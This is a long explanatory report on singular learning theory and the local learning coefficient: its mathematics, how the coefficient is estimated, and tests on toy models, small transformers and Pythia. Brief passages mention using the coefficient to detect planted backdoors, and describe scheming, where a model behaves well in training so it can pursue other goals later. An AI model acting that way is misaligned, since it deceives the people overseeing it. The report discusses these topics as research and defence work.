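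Open Philanthropy (2017) then recommended another $3.75 million over three years, while recalling that it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach the year before. Despite its low opinion of agent foundations, it gave MIRI $4.25 million across the two grants, more than two and a half times what it awarded Timaeus in January 2025. Both grants were for the organisation as a whole, so MIRI could also spend them on its newer research.

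The advisers' point about deep learning looks stronger now than it did then. In its 2025 call, which was mostly about language models, Open Philanthropy wrote that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and so within the 20 years. A theory of how such networks learn is clearly relevant to that future, but it is much harder to show that a theory of ideal reasoners is.

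### The argument from testability

On this argument, SLT's main advantage over agent foundations is that it defines quantities researchers can estimate in a trained network. The most important is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is around a parameter setting. A lower LLC means the network is effectively simpler. Timaeus explains it as a measure of how far someone must disturb the parameters before the network's behaviour changes meaningfully. If the theory implies that a network will move from a simple, inaccurate solution to a complex, accurate one, the LLC should rise as the loss falls. If it does not, something is wrong with the theory, the estimate, or the assumption that the theory applies to that network.

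Logical induction offers no such check. Its theorems hold for any reasoner that satisfies the betting criterion, so a chatbot that gives bad odds on the digits of π fails the criterion but doesn't disprove the theorems. Funders can see the appeal of having something to measure. In its call for alignment research, UK AISI asks what distinguishes training runs that end in memorisation from those that end in generalisation, and mentions the training loss and the LLC as quantities to track.

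The difference is smaller than it first appears, though. Watanabe's results are also theorems about an idealised reasoner, the Bayesian learner, so no training run can refute them either. An experiment can refute the further claim that networks trained by gradient descent behave similarly. SLT has a practical link between its ideal learner and a real network. Agent foundations mostly lacks such a link, but someone might build one. For example, Open Philanthropy suggested that researchers could test methods for identifying agents in simulated environments where agent-like behaviour emerges.

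A theory can also give researchers something to measure without making a risky prediction, meaning one made in advance that could easily turn out false if the theory were wrong. If researchers see the LLC change during training and then look for something the network learned at that moment, they may discover something useful, but this does little to test the theory. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob likes SLT as a model of Bayesian learning, but he objects when researchers find an interesting quantity in an experiment and assume that SLT's particular mathematics explains it. Other theories that borrow from thermodynamics might account for the same measurements.

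The team softened its early prediction about phase transitions. In 2023 it told Manifund that it had reasons to believe that phase transitions "dominate the training process". A year later it reported that larger models did not go through the same sharp transitions as small ones, but that the same theory applied to more gradual developmental stages. Richardson nevertheless wrote in 2025 that the agenda's key insight about phase transitions seemed to have been validated. The team may have been right to revise its view, and it disclosed the change plainly. But if both sharp and gradual changes fit the theory, finding either one supports it less than the 2023 proposal implied.

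Some of the team's later proposals were riskier. In 2024, the team expected a version of the LLC to help detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A backdoored model might compute its answers differently on slightly different kinds of input, and the measurement should detect this. Researchers can test the method by planting a backdoor and checking whether the measurement detects it.

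Even a theory that passes such tests may not help with the hardest alignment problems. Open Philanthropy noted that learning theory has historically offered limited insight into how models perform on data unlike their training data, and those are the conditions that worry safety researchers most. One of its main concerns was scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. To estimate how likely this is, researchers need to know both which solutions training favours and when a system with goals would choose to deceive. SLT could supply a theory only of the first, but Open Philanthropy thought the question could advance dramatically if someone connected the two kinds of theory.

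### What agent theorists want from a theory

Agent theorists would reply that a training run is the wrong test for their work, because they want concepts that will hold for future systems of any architecture rather than a description of today's networks. Examples include what it means to reason well with limited computing time, or to trust a successor more intelligent than oneself.

Researchers at MIRI have used chess to explain the idea. In 1950 Claude Shannon pointed out that a machine with unlimited time could play perfect chess by examining every possible line of play. No real machine could do this, but the description made clear what a practical chess program should approximate. MIRI's researchers argue that nobody yet has an equivalent description for an agent that must reason about itself and its successors, and that more computing power would not supply one, because people are still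 confused about what such an agent should do.

This is a fair reply, and Open Philanthropy accepted part of it. It acknowledged that agency research had lost touch with real systems partly because the research concerns powerful AI that does not exist yet. It also wanted safety techniques that would keep working far beyond human level, and was far from confident that any existing technique would. Experiments on current networks may provide little evidence about whatever replaces them. SLT is somewhat general too, since Watanabe's theorems cover a wide class of statistical models, but the theorems concern learning, not what a well-behaved agent would want or how it should decide.

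If no present system can show whether a concept in agent theory is the right one, a funder has to trust experts, and in 2016 the experts were mostly unimpressed. The first donors to Timaeus also relied on people they trusted, but they could reasonably expect experiments to provide some evidence within a year or so, which made a small early grant easier to justify.

The two camps overlap. Timaeus named Wentworth and Kosoy among its prominent endorsers in 2024, and both became known for theoretical work of the kind that Open Philanthropy had doubted. Wentworth studies whether different minds, human or artificial, arrive at the same basic concepts. Kosoy develops a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Open Philanthropy examined five papers in 2016, including an unfinished one of hers, which received very mixed reviews. She had also reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* favourably.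 A theory of how networks learn would be useful to both researchers, because Wentworth's question depends on how networks come to represent patterns in the world, and Kosoy's depends on when a learner can be relied on in new conditions.

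## What does the theory say about learning, and how is it measured?

The case for singular learning theory (SLT) as a testable theory depends largely on the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC has an exact mathematical definition, but researchers can only estimate it in a large network, and the estimates depend heavily on the settings they choose.

### Singular models

A tiny network that multiplies its input x by one parameter, a, and then by another, b, outputs abx. If the right output is always 6x, then every pair of parameters whose product is 6 is a perfect solution, including a = 2 and b = 3, or a = 1 and b = 6. The network has two parameters but can compute only the same functions as the one-parameter model y = cx, so counting parameters overstates its complexity by a factor of two.

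Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the standard definition, which comes from Watanabe. A model is regular if it meets two conditions:

- Different parameter settings always give different predictions.
- At every setting, a small change in any direction changes the predictions in proportion to its size. In technical terms, the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the predictions are to each small change, is positive definite everywhere.

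A model that fails either condition is singular. The tiny network fails both, because a and b can vary along the curve ab = 6 without changing its output.

That freedom is a symmetry of the kind Murfet called rather boring. Other kinds of freedom depend on the solution and the data. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) give several examples in *From Global to Local*. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If one of these units outputs zero for every input in the data, its outgoing parameters can take any value without affecting the loss. If two units have identical incoming parameters, only the sum of their outgoing parameters matters. Counting parameters does not capture such differences between networks of the same size.

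### The learning coefficient

SLT measures this freedom by volume. Let K(w) be the excess loss at the parameter setting w, meaning how much higher the loss is there than at the best setting nearby. The loss here is the average over all the data the network could meet, not only its training examples. Now choose a small tolerance, ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose excess loss is below ε. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, and the learning coefficient λ gives the rate:

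V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant. The full formula also includes a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly than ε^λ. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain almost as good as the best one even under a very strict tolerance.

The coefficient λ is lower when the loss is flatter around its minimum. In a model with one parameter w and K = w², the excess loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If K = w⁴ instead, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. The second interval is ten times as long as the first when ε is 0.0001 (0.2 compared with 0.02), and a hundred times as long when ε is 0.00000001 (0.02 compared with 0.0002).

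In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near the best setting is shaped like a bowl. In the simplest case, K is the sum of d squares, and the settings within the tolerance fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. A steeper bowl squashes the ball into an ellipsoid, which changes c but not λ. Half the parameter count is therefore a reasonable measure of complexity for regular models, but it is the same for every solution, so it can't distinguish a simple one from a complicated one.

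Singular models have lower coefficients. In the tiny network, the excess loss is proportional to (ab − 6)², and the good settings form a thin strip along the curve ab = 6. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, as for the one-parameter model. If the right output were always zero, the excess loss would be proportional to a²b², and the perfect settings would form a cross made up of the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The coefficient would still be 1/2, but the crossing point would add extra volume, which produces the logarithm in the full formula.

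Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues defined a local version, the LLC, which measures volume only around one minimum. This made the idea much more useful for deep learning, because training can end at any of a vast number of minima and nobody expects it to find the best one. They also proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters.

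The LLC can also be interpreted as roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the parameters when an already small tolerance is halved. At a solution with an LLC of 60, each halving requires another 60 bits.

Exact values are hard to find. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding one generally takes mathematical analysis specific to the model, and it gives only upper bounds for the fairly simple networks it studies. For anything like a language model, researchers have to estimate the value.

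### The free energy formula

The LLC affects how a Bayesian learner divides its belief among parameter settings. After seeing n examples, the learner gives each setting a weight equal to its prior weight times e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on those examples. The free energy of a region, F, is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it, so the learner places more belief in regions with lower free energy. If one region's free energy is 5 lower than another's, it has about 150 times as much weight.

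For large n, Watanabe's theory gives this approximation:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is now the loss at the best setting in the region, λ is the region's learning coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. The term nL measures how badly that setting fits the data and grows in proportion to the number of examples. The term λ log n is a penalty for complexity and grows far more slowly.

The second term follows from the volume formula. After n examples, settings with an excess loss much above 1/n have lost nearly all their weight. The remaining settings fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The total weight is then about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is nL + λ log n. In a regular model, the complexity term becomes (d/2) log n, the classical penalty for having d parameters.

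Furman and Lau (2024) explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data is about L + λ/n, where λ is the LLC and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, an LLC of 10 adds about 0.001 to that loss and an LLC of 1,000 adds 0.1. A huge network with a low LLC can therefore generalise like a smaller one.

Both formulas leave out smaller terms, and the standard proofs assume that the examples are independent of one another, which words in a text are not. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) call this assumption a severe weakness for applications to language. They avoid the problem by treating each chunk of text that a model reads at once as a single example, which is reasonable for a model's initial training on text. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet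 explain what models gain from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when developers do much of their alignment work.

### A phase transition worked through

Suppose a network has two regions of good solutions. Region A has a loss of 0.30 and a learning coefficient of 10, so it is crude but simple. Region B has a loss of 0.28 and a coefficient of 60, so it is more accurate but more complex. The formula gives these free energies:

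| Number of examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Region with more belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 369 | 694 | A |
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 3,353 | A |
| 25,350 | 7,706 | 7,706 | Neither |
| 50,000 | 15,108 | 14,649 | B |

Region B's loss is 0.02 lower than region A's on every example, but its complexity penalty is 50 log n higher. The two differences balance when 0.02n = 50 log n, near n = 25,350. Learning favors A below that number and B above it.

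The learner favours A by more than 200 to 1 when it has 300 fewer examples than at the switch, and favours B by the same odds when it has 300 more. Almost all its belief moves from A to B while the data grow by about 2 per cent. This abrupt switch is a phase transition in SLT's sense, and no sudden change in the setup causes it.

The learner also switches late. By the generalisation formula, B predicts new data better than A once 50/n falls below 0.02, which happens after 2,500 examples. But A has built up such a lead by then that a Bayesian learner keeps to A, the simpler solution, for another 22,850 examples.

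Watanabe described this as internal model selection, meaning selection among solutions within a single model. *Patterning* (2026) summarises the principle as a Bayesian preference for the solutions with the lowest learning coefficients. This can't happen in the same way in a regular model, because both regions would have a coefficient of d/2. The complexity terms would cancel, and the region with the lower loss would be favoured from early on.

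The example also shows that a numerical prediction would need accurate measurements of the coefficients. A difference of 10 between the small terms that the formula ignores would move the switch by only about 550 examples. But if the true coefficients were twice the measured ones, the switch would come near 54,500 examples instead of 25,350. The predicted direction of the switch, from the simpler solution to the more accurate one, is much less sensitive to such errors.

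### How researchers estimate the LLC

Because nobody can directly measure a volume in a billion dimensions, Lau and colleagues measure how much the loss rises when they slightly change the parameters. If the solution is highly degenerate, most of these changes barely raise the loss.

The usual tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. The method has four steps:

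1. Start from the trained parameters, called the centre, and record the loss there.
2. Change the parameters slightly, many times over. Each change combines a push downhill on the loss for a small random batch of data, a pull back towards the centre, and some random noise.
3. Throw away the early part of this path, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at the centre from that average, and multiply the difference by nβ.

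As a formula, the last step is:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at the centre)

The number β is called the inverse temperature. With β = 1, the sampler would approximate the ordinary Bayesian distribution. A lower β weakens the push toward lower loss, so the sampler ranges more widely. The usual choice is β = 1/log n, because Watanabe proved that with this value and perfect sampling, the estimate is right on average as n becomes large. For a million examples, nβ is then about 72,400. If the average sampled loss is 0.001 above the loss at the centre, the estimated LLC is about 72.

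The one-parameter examples show why the formula works. Random samples have an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ) when K = w² and 1/(4nβ) when K = w⁴. Multiplying by nβ recovers the coefficients 1/2 and 1/4. This also works for other shapes, apart from the logarithmic corrections.

The pull towards the centre is meant to keep the estimate local, as the definition requires. Without it, the sampler could drift to a different solution and measure that one instead. The researcher has to choose the strength of the pull, γ. If γ is too small, the sampler drifts away, and if it is too large, the pull determines where the samples fall and the loss has little effect.

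Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula that makes the second problem precise. For a bowl-shaped loss, a direction with curvature μ should contribute 1/2 to the LLC. With the pull included, it contributes:

1/2 × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

A direction therefore counts in full only if nβμ is much larger than γ. If the two are equal, it contributes 1/4, the same as a direction in which the loss grows as w⁴, so the estimate alone is not enough to tell a gently curved direction from a degenerate one.

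The researcher must also choose a step size. If the steps are too small, the samples stay too close to the centre in the time available and the estimate comes out low. If they are too large, the sampler overshoots and the loss can rise sharply, sometimes until the computer returns an error. In practice people try many combinations of settings and keep one that gives stable results, which is sensible, although a stable estimate can still be wrong. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes such a search over step size, nβ and γ at several points in training, and leaves open how robust the procedure is.

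### Tests against known answers

When the estimator appeared in 2023, there was little evidence that it was accurate. Furman and Lau point out that it had recovered the right answer only in toy models with two parameters. Repeated runs on a network of about two million parameters gave results similar to each other, but nobody knew what the right answer was.

Furman and Lau's 2024 test used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another and are larger versions of the tiny network with output abx. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's loss has a complicated, degenerate shape. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had just worked out the exact learning coefficient for deep linear networks of any size. Furman and Lau generated many random networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values. The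 later version of Lau and colleagues' paper includes deep linear networks of the same size.

They also checked whether using small batches of data had made the estimates less accurate. Small batches speed up the sampler but remove the guarantee of unbiased results. In a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each, they compared SGLD, which uses small batches, with an older method that uses the full dataset at every step. The two methods gave closely matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones.

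Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the perfect solutions, while Furman and Lau measured the LLC at solutions picked at random. They expected the two values to be close but couldn't be sure. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided this uncertainty by constructing solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions possible, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were more typical, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation soon becomes too slow as networks grow.

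They compared five samplers, each across a range of step sizes. All five could give accurate averages at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD's average error was near zero, a significant share of its runs broke down. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two versions that adapt the step to each parameter, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of solutions correctly. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jumped far above d/2, the theoretical maximum, so the user could see that something was wrong. On a small language model, plain SGLD could instead return plausible but inaccurate numbers with no obvious warning.

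The errors also depended on the type of solution. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers consistently overestimated it at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Researchers mostly use the LLC to track changes in degeneracy, so if the error also changes with degeneracy, part of an apparent rise or fall could come from the sampler.

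These are good tests, but deep linear networks are an easy case in one respect. Their LLC is always half the number of directions in which the solution is pinned down. Flatter shapes such as w⁴, which distinguish SLT from simply counting free directions, never affect the LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extrapolating too freely from deep linear networks for this reason.

Existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly require that the slope of the loss not grow too fast as the parameters move away from the centre. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers don't meet this requirement, so the proofs don't cover them. The method works on these networks anyway, and explaining why is an open problem.

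For ordinary networks, researchers have had to check LLC estimates indirectly. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Practitioners already believed that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum favour simpler solutions, and these settings gave lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. The estimates differed between the networks even though the training loss had fallen almost to zero in most of them. This shows that the estimator responds to something relevant, but not that its values are correct.

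### Compression as a test on language models

The most ambitious indirect check is *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which UK AISI paid for. Its five authors, from Timaeus and UK AISI, reasoned that if a network uses little of its capacity, storing its parameters less precisely should do little damage. Compression would then give a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on SGLD.

Urdshals and colleagues proved a theorem about two-part codes, which describe a model and then use it to encode the data. Under the theory's assumptions, there is a two-part code whose extra length, compared with a code built from the true source of the data, grows as λ log n. For regular models, it grows as (d/2) log n. They also argued, less formally, that the number of bits each parameter needs, for a fixed tolerated loss, should increase linearly with the LLC.

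They tested this on Pythia, a family of public language models whose developers saved copies, or checkpoints, throughout training. The models ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the team estimated the LLC and then compressed the model by several methods until its loss rose by 0.5.

| Method | What it does to the model | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
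| Quantisation | Rounds each parameter to one of a limited set of values | Straight line over selected checkpoints, with R² of 0.98 or more |
| Factorisation | Replaces large matrices with products of smaller ones | A higher LLC mostly goes with less compressibility, but the relation flattens late in training for the largest model |
| Proportional noise | Adds random noise scaled to each parameter | A higher LLC mostly goes with less tolerance of noise |
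| Uniform noise | Adds noise of the same size to every parameter | More complicated, probably because the parameters change in size during training |
| Pruning | Switches off randomly chosen attention heads, the parts that move information between words, and briefly retrains | Results too irregular to compare |

The quantisation results are strikingly close to a straight line, which would have an R² of 1. The researchers treat this as an independent check that SGLD captures something meaningful in models of this size. But they left all checkpoints after step 90,000 out of the fits because the original training seemed unstable, and they also excluded some earlier ones.

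A bigger difficulty is that both quantities rise during training. Almost any measure that grows steadily as a model learns would correlate with compressibility across the checkpoints of one run. Urdshals and colleagues found that the curves look similar when they plot compressibility against the training step instead of the LLC. A harder test would compare how well models compress when they have trained for equally long but have different LLCs.

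The estimates are also implausibly small, in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. The team lists this as a serious problem. By their formula, an LLC of 300 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model would mean about 0.00000004 bits per parameter at a tolerance of 0.5. The formula is meant for much smaller tolerances and ignores constants, so it can't be expected to give the right number here. Still, the experiment supports the predicted straight line, but not its slope or the size of the LLC.

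### How far the settings matter

Pythia-6.9B appears to be the largest model with a published LLC estimate. One estimate took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip, so computing time alone would not rule out somewhat larger models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B, a language model, to score other models' answers, then using SGLD on it to measure susceptibilities, which describe how a network's sampled behaviour responds to small changes in the data. This extends the use of SGLD to nine billion parameters, but not the estimation of the LLC.

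The settings for these large models differ greatly from those in the tests with known answers. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran 50,000 steps for each deep linear network and kept the last tenth. For Pythia models of a billion parameters or more, Urdshals and colleagues ran four paths of 100 steps each. They found the usual value of β too small for stable estimates, so they set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. Under Ji and colleagues' formula, these settings give full weight only to directions with a curvature well above 10, which might partly explain why the estimates were so low. For Gemma, the researchers used an nβ of 300 and a γ of 50,000, so the pull towards the centre was more than 160 times as strong as for Pythia.

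The estimates change with the choice of β, although in principle they hardly should, because multiplying by nβ cancels its effect. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that temperature acts somewhat like the resolution of a microscope, so that different values bring out coarser or finer features of the loss. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, and assume that any distortion stays roughly constant during training. This is more reasonable than comparing absolute values across models, but the benchmark on deep linear networks gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

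The estimate can also go wrong at checkpoints from the middle of training. The estimator subtracts the loss at the centre, which is assumed to be the lowest point nearby. A network that is still learning hasn't reached a low point, so the sampler may find lower losses as it moves. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a slope with no curvature the estimate is negative, which makes no sense for a measure of complexity.

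Researchers can avoid this baseline by measuring how much the loss varies between samples rather than its average. At a true minimum and with ideal sampling, this also gives the LLC. But the loss also varies between batches of data, even when the parameters are fixed. Cai measured the loss several times at each parameter setting to estimate this noise and subtract it.

The correction changed the trend in five small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. After 40 passes through the data, noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected figure. In all five networks, the uncorrected figure fell between then and the hundredth pass, while the corrected figure reached a low point in the middle of training and then rose. Cai doesn't claim that the corrected figure is the LLC at these checkpoints, because a slope also distorts it. But researchers who use such curves to track a network's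 development could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they had removed the noise.

Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, raise a more basic doubt about large models. When they tested the sampler on Pythia-1B with the usual pull towards the centre, it moved individual parameters by several times their size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring settings equivalent to the trained one. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected almost nothing else. The researchers found no published standard for how far the samples should be allowed to move in a model this size.

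They solved this by disturbing one component of the network at a time, within a region where they had checked that the predictions stayed the same. They could then split each estimate into a part due to ordinary curvature and a part due to flatter, more complicated shapes. The second part is what a sampler picks up beyond curvature when it moves outside that region. This split helps show what the LLC adds to curvature, which researchers have long used to judge which parameters matter. Urdshals and colleagues argue that degeneracy matters more than curvature for how far a model can be compressed. Testing this in large language models requires computing both on the same samples, which the Pythia compression study did not do.

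## Which predictions about training runs were tested, and what was found?

The most exact test of SLT in this research used a network with only 18 parameters. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated that a Bayesian learner should switch from one solution to another at about 601 examples, and found the switch between 600 and 700. They did not observe the same switch in ordinary training. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. They had expected phase transitions but found stages of development, some long and gradual.

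### What the 2023 proposal promised

The 2023 Manifund proposal named two cases to study and a wider group of models already known to contain circuits. Hoogland reported on the work in 2024.

| Promise in 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Finish the analysis of the toy model of superposition | Done by Chen and colleagues |
| Do a similar analysis for induction heads | Done by Hoogland and colleagues in a small language model |
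| Look for transitions in a variety of other models | Partly done; the same paper covers a second small transformer |
| Sort the parameters at each transition into state and control variables | Not done when Hoogland closed the project |
| Interpret the networks at each transition and compare them with the finished ones | Partly done, with more under way in 2024 |
| Assess in confidence whether the research could speed up AI capabilities | Hoogland's closing report gives no outcome |

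In the mathematics of sudden change, state variables are the ones that jump, and control variables are the slowly changing ones that set off the jump. The team had not finished sorting the network's parameters into these two groups. Knowing which parameters jump would have directly tested whether each transition might involve most of the network, one of the four ways the agenda could fail. Hoogland wrote that the team would do the sorting "in the next few months", and the report that closed the project repeated the sentence. He still called the project "a major success" and considered SLT's main predictions validated in several settings.

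The team already had some of the answers when it applied for funding, since its proposal mentions preliminary results on the toy model from the June 2023 summit. The finished paper acknowledges an Australian Research Council award to Susan Wei and a gift from Google, but no alignment funder. The transformer paper credits Lightspeed Grants with supporting one of its authors, Liam Carroll, and Google with providing some of the computing.

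### A predicted switch in a toy model

The toy model compresses six inputs into two hidden units and is trained to reproduce them. Only one input is active at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. The network has twelve weights and six biases, one added to each output. Each input has two weights, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a page. In the solutions that matter here, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon.

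A hexagon represents all six inputs and has a loss of 0.04819, compared with 0.06874 for a pentagon, which represents only five. But the hexagon also constrains three more parameters, the two weights and the bias of the sixth input. Each of these adds 1/2 to the LLC, which rises from 7 to 8.5.

Chen and colleagues put these values into the free energy formula. The two solutions are equally likely when the hexagon's advantage in fit equals its penalty for complexity:

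0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The predicted switch comes at n = 601. The 2.75 stands for constant terms that the basic formula leaves out. Chen and colleagues assumed that these came mainly from the learner's prior, which favours small parameters and so counts against the hexagon. Without the 2.75, the predicted switch would come near 445 examples.

To test this, Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian distribution, using a slower and more reliable method than the one researchers use to estimate the LLC in large networks. For each of ten datasets at every sample size, they drew 3,000 parameter settings and sorted them by the number of corners in the polygon. The samples shifted from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. Below 400 examples, the sorting became unreliable, and they warn against giving much weight to any agreement there.

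This is a good test because the losses and coefficients were derived mathematically, not fitted to the samples. The formula could easily have failed, for example if hexagons had dominated at 200 examples or pentagons at 2,000. However, the calculation and the result appeared in the same paper, so there is no public record that the prediction came first. The authors also had some freedom in choosing the constant, but the prediction would have been roughly right without it.

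The test provides less evidence about what is distinctive in SLT, because the LLC for the pentagon and hexagon is half the number of directions in which the solution is constrained. Chen and colleagues note that simpler mathematics is enough to derive the free energy in such cases.

Chen and colleagues next trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started it close to a square, a crude solution, to make it more likely to pass through several others. In a typical run, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. An appendix collects the runs that had such a transition, seven from 30 random seeds. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the Bayesian distribution at 100 examples. These runs also settled at the loss values of known polygons, and the polygons with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs.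 At the most degenerate squares, the estimator returned negative values, which are impossible for the true LLC, but it still ranked the solutions correctly.

These transitions were noticeable from the loss alone. Measuring the LLC also showed that the network became more complex each time. Researchers studying simpler networks had already found for years that training tends to move from simple solutions to complex ones. SLT offers an explanation for this pattern, but so do the older theories, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

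Chen and colleagues proposed that every transition in training has a matching Bayesian phase transition. The clearest evidence against this would be a transition to a solution with both lower loss and lower LLC, since Bayesian learning would have favored that solution from the start. Of the eight kinds of transition they saw in training, six appeared to have a Bayesian match, and the analysis of the other two was inconclusive.

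The hypothesis doesn't hold in reverse. The move from pentagon to hexagon, the predicted switch confirmed most clearly in the Bayesian samples, did not appear in training. A barrier of high loss may separate the two solutions, or the move may be very unlikely at any one step. The most common transition in the plotted runs was from a kind of square to a pentagon. The predicted Bayesian switch between those two is near 380 examples, just below the range where the Bayesian samples were easy to sort.

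### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues moved to networks where nobody could calculate the LLC exactly. The first was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on ordinary text. It had two layers of attention heads and none of the other layers that a full language model has. The second, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression. It read a series of input-output pairs that followed a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. The rule changed from one series to the next, so the network had to infer it from the examples in each series. Learning from the input this way, without any change to the parameters, is called in-context learning.

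They estimated the LLC at many points in training, drew a smooth curve through the estimates, and marked a boundary between stages wherever the curve went flat. They then looked for changes in what each network could do and how it did it.

| Network and steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts each word fragment from the one before it |
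| Language, 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common longer sequences and starts to use word position |
| Language, 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that look at the previous fragment begin to form |
| Language, 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| Language, 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |
| Regression, 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
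| Regression, 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression, 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many parameters shrink towards zero |
| Regression, 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression, 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Performance on unusually large inputs is roughly constant |

The order in which the heads formed in the language model makes sense, because an induction head needs an earlier head to record which fragment came before which in order to continue a repeated pattern. The earlier heads began to form in the third stage and the induction heads in the fourth. But the two sets of heads had started to work together near the beginning of the second stage, thousands of steps before either showed its characteristic behaviour.

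The team had said beforehand that it expected a transition for induction heads, a fairly safe prediction because other researchers had already seen them form quickly. Nobody predicted how many stages there would be, when they would start, or that the LLC would fall in some of them. Hoogland and colleagues say they justify using flat points in the LLC curve to mark stage boundaries empirically, and that the theoretical reason "remains unclear". Their working hypothesis is that at each boundary a part of the network has settled for a part of the data.

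Most of the boundaries lined up with other changes in the networks, which is real evidence for the method, since it would have failed if none had. But the researchers chose many of their other measures to suit the stages they had found, and they kept the language model's last stage although they found no significant change in it. A one-layer language model fitted less neatly. Like the two-layer model, it became best at predicting from single fragments at step 900, but this was its second boundary, not its first. Its LLC had dropped between steps 400 and 900, and the researchers did not closely investigate why.

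The boundaries also depend on choices such as how often to save the network, how much to smooth the curve, and how flat a point must be to count as flat. Once someone has made these choices, a computer can find the stages automatically, but other choices could give different stages.

Simpler measures would have found some of the boundaries:

- The loss curve clearly shows the first two boundaries in the regression network, but many of the other stages are invisible in it.
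- Standard measures of curvature miss three of the four regression boundaries. They also sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the LLC. From about step 20,000, for example, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising.
- Principal component analysis, a common way to reduce many measurements to a few, did better. Hoogland and colleagues applied it to the networks' outputs over the course of training. In the language model, the path of the outputs had distinctive turning points at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000.

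The third method does not depend on SLT. Other researchers had already used it to find the first of these turning points in language models of up to 13 billion parameters, far larger than the ones here. It matched the LLC less closely in the regression network, where its turning points came at about 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900 steps and the LLC boundaries at 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000. The comparison with curvature is also limited, because the researchers measured the total curvature and the largest curvatures, which mostly reflect the steepest directions. A measure that gave more weight to the flat directions might have done better.

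### When the loss barely moved

The strongest case for the LLC comes from the middle of the regression run. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, more than half of the run, the loss fell by only 0.12, compared with 2.53 before step 40,000. Someone watching the loss would have concluded that the network had almost finished learning, but the estimated LLC fell by 56.4 over the same period, about a third of its earlier rise.

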